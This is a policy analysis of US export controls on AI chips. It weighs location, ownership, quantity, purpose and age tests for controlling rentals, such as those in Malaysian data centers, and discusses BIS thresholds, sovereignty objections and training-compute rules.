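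His statements about smuggling are hard to reconcile. The Vanguard USA reports that on 12 November he said some tenants of Malaysian data centers had imported processors and later re-exported them. Six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need to see shipping manifests before acting, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He may have been distinguishing re-exports in general from those that break US rules.

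Electricity use alone will not show which chips a data center is running. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. Even if both did, a reading of 7 megawatts for the processors alone could mean 10,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 158,320,000, or 7,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of 252,000,000. A sudden fall in consumption could still prompt an inspection, but Johari has not said whether officials would inspect sites or collect serial numbers.

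Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 have begun operating. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for tenants who bring their own servers, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. If the law places the duty on the building's operator alone, a tenant could rent its processors to a company in Shenzhen without that company's name appearing in any Malaysian record.

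## Where to draw the line between controlled and uncontrolled use

A chip's origin is easy to prove but of little help in deciding whether to restrict its use, because nearly every H100 came from Taiwan. Lawmakers who want a narrower boundary have six main candidates. In their simplest form, these would control a chip if:

- Location: the chip is outside the United States.
- Border crossing: the finished chip has ever crossed an international border.
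- Parent: the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Amount: one user has access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- Purpose: the user does military, intelligence or weapons work.
- Time limit: the chip is less than eight years old.

The eight years are only an example, since the US chip rules have no time limit. Five cases show how the tests differ:

- A startup in Virginia trains its own model on 1,000 Taiwan-made H100s.
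- The Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia.
- A bank in Kuala Lumpur uses 200 H100s of its own to detect fraud.
- A Malaysian cloud provider rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a local software company, and a Chinese group then takes over the software company.
- In 2033, a dealer in Penang sells 64 ten-year-old H100s to a Malaysian university.

The table shows whether each test would control the chips. The last row assumes that the rules of December 2026 still apply in 2033.

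| Test | Virginia startup | Chinese-owned renter in Virginia | Malaysian bank | Cloud customer with new Chinese parent | Second-hand chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Border crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent | No | Yes | No | After the takeover | No |
| Amount | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Purpose | No | Unknown | No | Unknown | No |
| Time limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
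| Parent and amount combined | No | Yes | No | After the takeover | No |
| US license under current rules | No | No | To buy the chips | After the takeover | For the sale |

BIS says it is concerned about large-scale computing for companies from China and similar countries, which occurs in the second and fourth cases. The parent test covers only those two cases. Adding the amount test doesn't change the result in any of the cases, but it would exempt a Chinese-owned travel agency that rents eight chips.

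### Location and past border crossings

A location test is easy to apply, because an inspector can find out where a chip is without learning anything about its user. It also fits ECRA, which gives BIS power over chips abroad. But it covers the bank and the university, and a Shenzhen company can avoid it by renting computing power in Virginia. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore tells operators to look at who receives the computing power as well as where the servers are.

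The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a more refined location test, which divided the world into Tier 1 (the United States and 18 close allies), Tier 3 (Macau and the D:5 countries) and Tier 2 (everywhere else). According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), companies from Tier 1 could have applied for an approval with no fixed chip limit. It would have let them place up to 25 percent of their total AI computing power in Tier 2, and up to 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

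An American company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s could therefore have placed 28,000 in Malaysia. To place more there, it would have had to add chips elsewhere, for instance in Texas. BIS would have counted the Texas chips without regulating what anyone did with them.

Testing whether a chip has crossed a border gives the same result in all five cases, so it does not distinguish them. A past crossing would help Congress show that it has power over a chip, as in *Scarborough*, but a rule based only on that would cover the startup and leave out a Chinese processor that never leaves China. Manufacturers could also restructure production to avoid the rule. If TSMC packaged some H100s in Arizona and others in Taiwan, identical chips in neighboring racks in Texas could have a different legal status. Applying the test would require production records, which Nvidia has.

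### The user's parent company

Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of its shares. As worded, BIS's November 2026 rule appears to make Volvo a restricted company. A Swedish data center would then need a license to rent it 1,000 H100s for developing driver-assistance software, but not to rent them to a Swedish competitor. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much influence Beijing has over the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule treats these subsidiaries alike, but BIS could consider their differences when it reviews license applications case by case.

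The test leaves out companies that have moved their headquarters. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025. Such a move can be a genuine change of business or a way to get American chips, and the new address does not show which. A Chinese investor could also hold 49 percent of a Singapore company and control it through a side contract.

Congress chose a stricter test in its 2024 law on TikTok, which covers a company if persons from a foreign adversary own at least 20 percent of it. Using that test for chip controls would make restructuring harder but would cover many more companies. Two Chinese investors, for example, have together held nearly 20 percent of the German carmaker Mercedes-Benz.

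Whatever the ownership threshold, a data center has to know who owns its customers throughout the contract, because a takeover like the one in the Malaysian cloud case can create a license requirement. A test based on individual users' nationality would require even more information, and it would cover a Chinese student in Ohio who doesn't work for anyone in China.

### The purpose of the computing

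A line based on the customer's purpose would most closely match the harm that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to prevent. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but it does not require evidence of any of them. It argues that computing at this level "can be used" for models that support such work. BIS uses the customer's parent company and the amount of computing as substitutes for a purpose it usually cannot observe.

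A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer's job occupies, but often not what the job is for. Encryption and confidentiality clauses may prevent it from looking. Even if it can look, it may not be able to tell, because a model that translates repair manuals can also translate intercepted messages. A customer could also train a general model in Johor for civilian use and later adapt it for military use on a few chips in China. A test based on use can also cover too much, for example if a single defense contract subjected all of a university's computing to controls.

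A purpose test works better when a false claim would do little harm. Under the January 2026 tariff, importers claim the exemptions for particular uses themselves, and the worst result for the government is usually a lost duty and a penalty case. BIS's narrow exclusion for commercial recommender systems is also a purpose test.

### A time limit

A time limit would end controls on the university's 64 H100s. Together they have a TPP of 1,013,248, about as much as 28 B200s, so the United States would give up little. The manufacturing date is easy to prove from the serial number.

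If controls ended once a chip reached a certain age, buyers could collect old chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia's H100 generation still powers some of the largest AI data centers in the United States, although newer chips have replaced it as the leading product. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, but a government with cheap power may accept that. If control lapsed after eight years, for example, all the H100s made in 2023 would be uncontrolled in 2031, and a buyer could stockpile them in a third country until then. Dealers would also have a reason to alter dates or move old processors onto different boards.

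A different kind of time limit protects people who bought before a rule existed. Under the federal ban on buying certain Chinese chips, agencies can keep using earlier purchases for their full lifecycle, according to DLA Piper (2026). BIS has not given foreign data centers this protection.

Control could also end when a chip falls far enough behind the best one available. The TPP threshold of 4,800 that BIS set for a single chip in October 2023 was 30 percent of an H100's TPP, and it is now 9 percent of a B300's. If BIS had kept the threshold at 30 percent of the leading chip, it would now be about 16,400, and the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, would no longer be covered. That would have been a large relaxation for a chip still in wide use. The drawback of indexing the threshold to the leading chip is that an old chip does the same work after a faster one appears.

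### The amount of computing

On its own, the amount test covers the Virginia startup, which nobody in the export control debate regards as a threat, so it needs to be combined with the parent test. Together, they keep small users out of the licensing system. An operator can apply the amount test with its own allocation logs, but customers may also rent from other providers, which those logs won't show.

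The present limit still allows a lot of computing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 757 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so developing such a model from the beginning would take longer.

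Customers can also combine many chips that each fall below the per-chip threshold. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, did not count against national limits under the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS also excludes such chips from the November 2026 rule, a Shenzhen company could rent 10,000 H20s in Johor without a license, for a combined TPP of 23,680,000.

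Consumer graphics processors raise a similar problem for controls on shipments. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years, and that better enforcement could cut that number by roughly two-thirds. The best ones cost less than a tenth as much as data center chips and offer about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Theoretical performance overstates their value for training, though, because they have less memory and slower connections.

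### The AI Diffusion Rule's thresholds

The designers of the AI Diffusion Rule wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few allied countries while leaving most trade alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore set the rule's limits by quantity.

A buyer outside Tier 3, with no Tier 3 parent, could order up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or 1,699 H100s, without a license. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said most chip orders were this small, and mentioned universities, medical institutions and research organizations. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, describes the quantity as well below what the most advanced AI models need for training.

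The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy. This would have given BIS a record of small purchases, but it has no such record of rentals below the present threshold. Purchases within the limit could still have added up over time, since a company could have bought 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. BIS excluded distributors and resales within a country, so a university in Bangkok could have used the exception to buy from an American exporter but not from a local dealer.

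The new 12,000,000 threshold applies to restricted companies that rent. WilmerHale calls it notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much, but that higher limit was for ordinary buyers, and restricted companies could not use it. For ordinary buyers in the five countries with the new license requirement, the November 2026 rule is stricter on small purchases because BIS removed the low-volume exception, as Holland & Knight reports.

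The closest thing to a rental limit in the Diffusion Rule was a promise required of Tier 1 companies that used the rule's main license exception. They had to certify that they would not rent customers from outside Tier 1 enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold takes about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, compared with the present limit of 757 H100s.

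BIS also used 10^26 operations to decide which model weights needed an export license, at a time when the most advanced models had taken roughly half as much. The control covered only closed weights, meaning weights that the developer keeps private. It worked differently from the chip limits in several ways:

- The level could rise on its own. BIS exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so better open models would have freed more closed ones.
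- A company that built a closed model on an open one came under control only if it added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If the open model took 8 × 10^25 operations, adding 3 × 10^25 would have been enough, because 25 percent of the new total is 2.75 × 10^25.
- A foreign model could be subject to the EAR because its developer trained it on covered chips.

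The weights control gave developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, because it did not apply to weights that anyone could download, including in China. It also depended on training records that only the developer had. It would not have covered a model just below the limit, even if later training made that model much more useful.

### How fixed thresholds drift

A fixed numerical limit can become stricter or looser without any change in the regulation, depending on its unit. The table compares four limits and one warning sign for two generations of Nvidia chips. The power figures assume eight-chip servers that draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s, excluding cooling.

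| Threshold | H100s | B200s | Total TPP with H100s | Total TPP with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rental limit | 757 | 333 | 12 million | 12 million |
| Diffusion Rule, one small buyer per year | 1,699 | 747 | 26.9 million | 26.9 million |
| Diffusion Rule, one Tier 2 country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,898 | 21,944 | 790 million | 790 million |
| May 2025 warning sign, 10 megawatts | 7,840 | 5,592 | 124 million | 201 million |
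| 200,000 chips (2026 proposal) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 3.2 billion | 7.2 billion |

A limit set in TPP allows fewer chips with each generation. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, so the present rental limit would allow 2,403 of them but only 222 B300s. The total computing power allowed stays the same, but customers' needs grow, so a retailer that keeps pace with its competitors can eventually reach a limit that BIS meant for AI laboratories.

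This does not prove that BIS should raise the number. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing, so 12,000,000 TPP will be enough to train a better model in 2030 than it is now. BIS might even have to lower the limit to keep restricted companies from training models of a certain ability, but to keep them a fixed distance behind American developers, it would have to raise the limit as those developers use more computing power. BIS has not said which of these it wants.

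A limit in megawatts instead loosens over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The 10-megawatt sign was only a reason for sellers to ask more questions, and it was far above the rental threshold. A site with 758 H100s needs less than one megawatt for its servers. A limit on the number of chips loosens fastest. The 200,000-chip figure comes from a proposal, reported in Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, under which countries buying more than that might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. BIS did not include it in the November 2026 rule.

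Regularly revising the threshold would deal with drift, but companies plan data centers years ahead and want to know the limits. The Diffusion Rule compromised by fixing national allocations for three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to set later ones because security needs and the industry were changing (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The November 2026 rule has no schedule for revising its threshold.

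### Lost sales and the rental gap

Chip makers and cloud companies argue that strict limits reduce American sales without improving security. Nvidia said in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would control technology already available in ordinary gaming computers. Brookings' *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership* predicted that the rule would reduce demand for US-designed chips and give other countries more reason to build computing systems without them.

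ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) adds the administrative objection that a national limit requires somebody to add up every supplier's sales, including those of foreign suppliers. If a country may receive 25,000 chips and three American companies apply to fill the quota, officials also have to choose among them. The burden would have fallen unevenly on sellers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the rule would make foreign expansion easier for a few trusted American cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon).

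Predictions that buyers will switch suppliers depend on whether they have another supplier. Satellite buyers did, and the American share of that market fell, though partly for other reasons. For AI chips, the alternative is mainly Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them inside China. A Malaysian company that could not get Nvidia chips in 2025 was therefore more likely to wait or rent than to switch. Huawei's output has probably grown since, so the case for expecting buyers to switch may be stronger now, but the 2025 forecasts did not measure actual losses.

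Supporters of tighter controls worry about what China can obtain through other countries. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic asked the administration to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, partly to curb smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in tighter controls. CNAS (2025) took a middle position, favoring limits on countries that could overtake the United States in AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and easy access to small quantities of chips elsewhere.

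The argument for closing the rental gap is that if BIS refuses to let a Shenzhen company buy 5,000 H100s, renting them in Johor still gives the company most of what BIS refused. A reasonable counterargument is that the United States should prefer renting to selling, because a provider can keep records of a rental and end it within hours, while nobody in the United States can recall a chip from Shenzhen. Rental also leaves the hardware in a country where Chinese authorities cannot seize it. However, ending a rental cannot undo the training a customer has already finished.

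BIS's policy does not consistently follow either view. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of H200s to China case by case, and it has since licensed hundreds of thousands of chips. Ten months later it restricted rentals that are easier to supervise than those sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, calls the H200 policy "strategically incoherent", arguing that applying it faithfully would block most sales, while applying it loosely would not address the security risks.

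### Sovereignty

Foreign governments object that US agencies decide what companies may do in other countries. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, describes the Diffusion Rule as dictating where chips could go, how their owners had to secure them and how countries could share AI capabilities. The European Commission protested in January 2025 because only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were in Tier 1. Germany was in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2, although EU law lets most goods move freely between them. The Commission argued that European buyers were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Morrison Foerster lists protests from industry, partners and allies as part of the background to the decision not to enforce the rule.

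The Malaysian cloud case raises the same objection in a narrower form. The provider, its customer and its chips are all in Malaysia, and Malaysian law allows the rental, but the provider still needs US permission to keep serving the customer after the takeover. The American answer is that the provider accepted this requirement when it bought hardware subject to US law. That answer is fair for chips sold with BIS's new notice, but less fair for chips bought earlier, when BIS treated rental as outside its rules in its published opinions.

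When China applied the principle in October 2025, announcing a rule on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff the next day. Other governments have also noticed that American policy changes quickly. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* describes foreign governments and businesses as improvising. A government that expects the rules to change again has less reason to build its own enforcement system around them.

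### Arguments about reaching into the United States

The main argument for controlling use inside the United States is consistency. The Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without a license, while a provider in Johor needs a license to rent it 758 of them. Malaysian companies could reasonably see this as protection for their American competitors. US providers would also be easier to supervise, which weakens the usual objection that a rule can't be enforced.

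Industry mainly objects to the cost. Every American cloud provider would have to investigate its customers' owners to find a small number of restricted companies. The unfinished 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have required some of this work. Customers who object could move to providers in Europe or Asia, though providers there that have covered chips already face BIS's rule for large rentals to restricted companies.

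Civil-liberties objections grow stronger as the rule gets broader. To enforce a purpose test, a provider would have to examine what its customers compute, which can include medical records, unpublished research and political writing. A licensing system could also restrict speech before it happens. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licenses for encryption code on this ground, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the court never settled the question.

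A narrow rule on Chinese-owned companies would have a better chance in court. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, despite free speech claims from the company and its users. The Court relied on the government's concern that China could collect data on Americans. Renting computing power to a Chinese-owned company raises a different concern, so the government would have to justify the restriction separately. The Delaware subsidiary's American employees could still argue that the rule limits their own work.

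These objections are strongest against a rule based on a chip's past border crossing. Such a rule would require startups, hospitals and hobbyists to get licenses in order to reach one large renter, and the government would have to process all their applications. A rule for restricted companies above a threshold would affect far fewer people, but its supporters would have to justify it by who the customer is rather than by the chip's past border crossing.

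### Rules on training runs

Some researchers would regulate the development of very large AI models directly, whatever chips the developer uses. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the number of operations used to train a model is currently the best first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts. They do not think it should determine by itself what precautions a developer must take. Their paper is about regulating developers, not about export controls, but regulators could apply its method without knowing where a chip came from or which borders it crossed.

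Some laws already set thresholds based on the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. At 40 percent of peak speed, the Virginia startup's 1,000 H100s would have to train one model for nearly ten months to reach the European figure and about eight years to reach the Californian one. The Chinese-owned renter's 5,000 would take about two months and a little over a year and a half, respectively. The bank's 200 chips would take four years to reach even 10^25 operations, which is far more than fraud detection would require.

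In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. A count of training operations may also miss the improvements developers now make after the main training run and the extra computing they let models use when answering.

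In a 2023 paper, Janet Egan and Heim suggested a way to combine the two approaches. Cloud providers would check the identity only of customers whose computing use exceeded a level relevant to the most advanced models, and the government would regularly adjust that level. Such a rule would exempt the bank and the university. It would probably cover the 5,000-chip renter in Virginia, but only if the level were well below what the largest developers now use.

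A law on training runs also works only if the government can regulate the developer. Congress can impose duties on a company in Virginia, even a Chinese-owned one, but a Beijing developer that trains in Johor and never offers its model in the United States can ignore them. In that case, Washington's influence comes mostly from the chips and the computing supplier's need for more of them.
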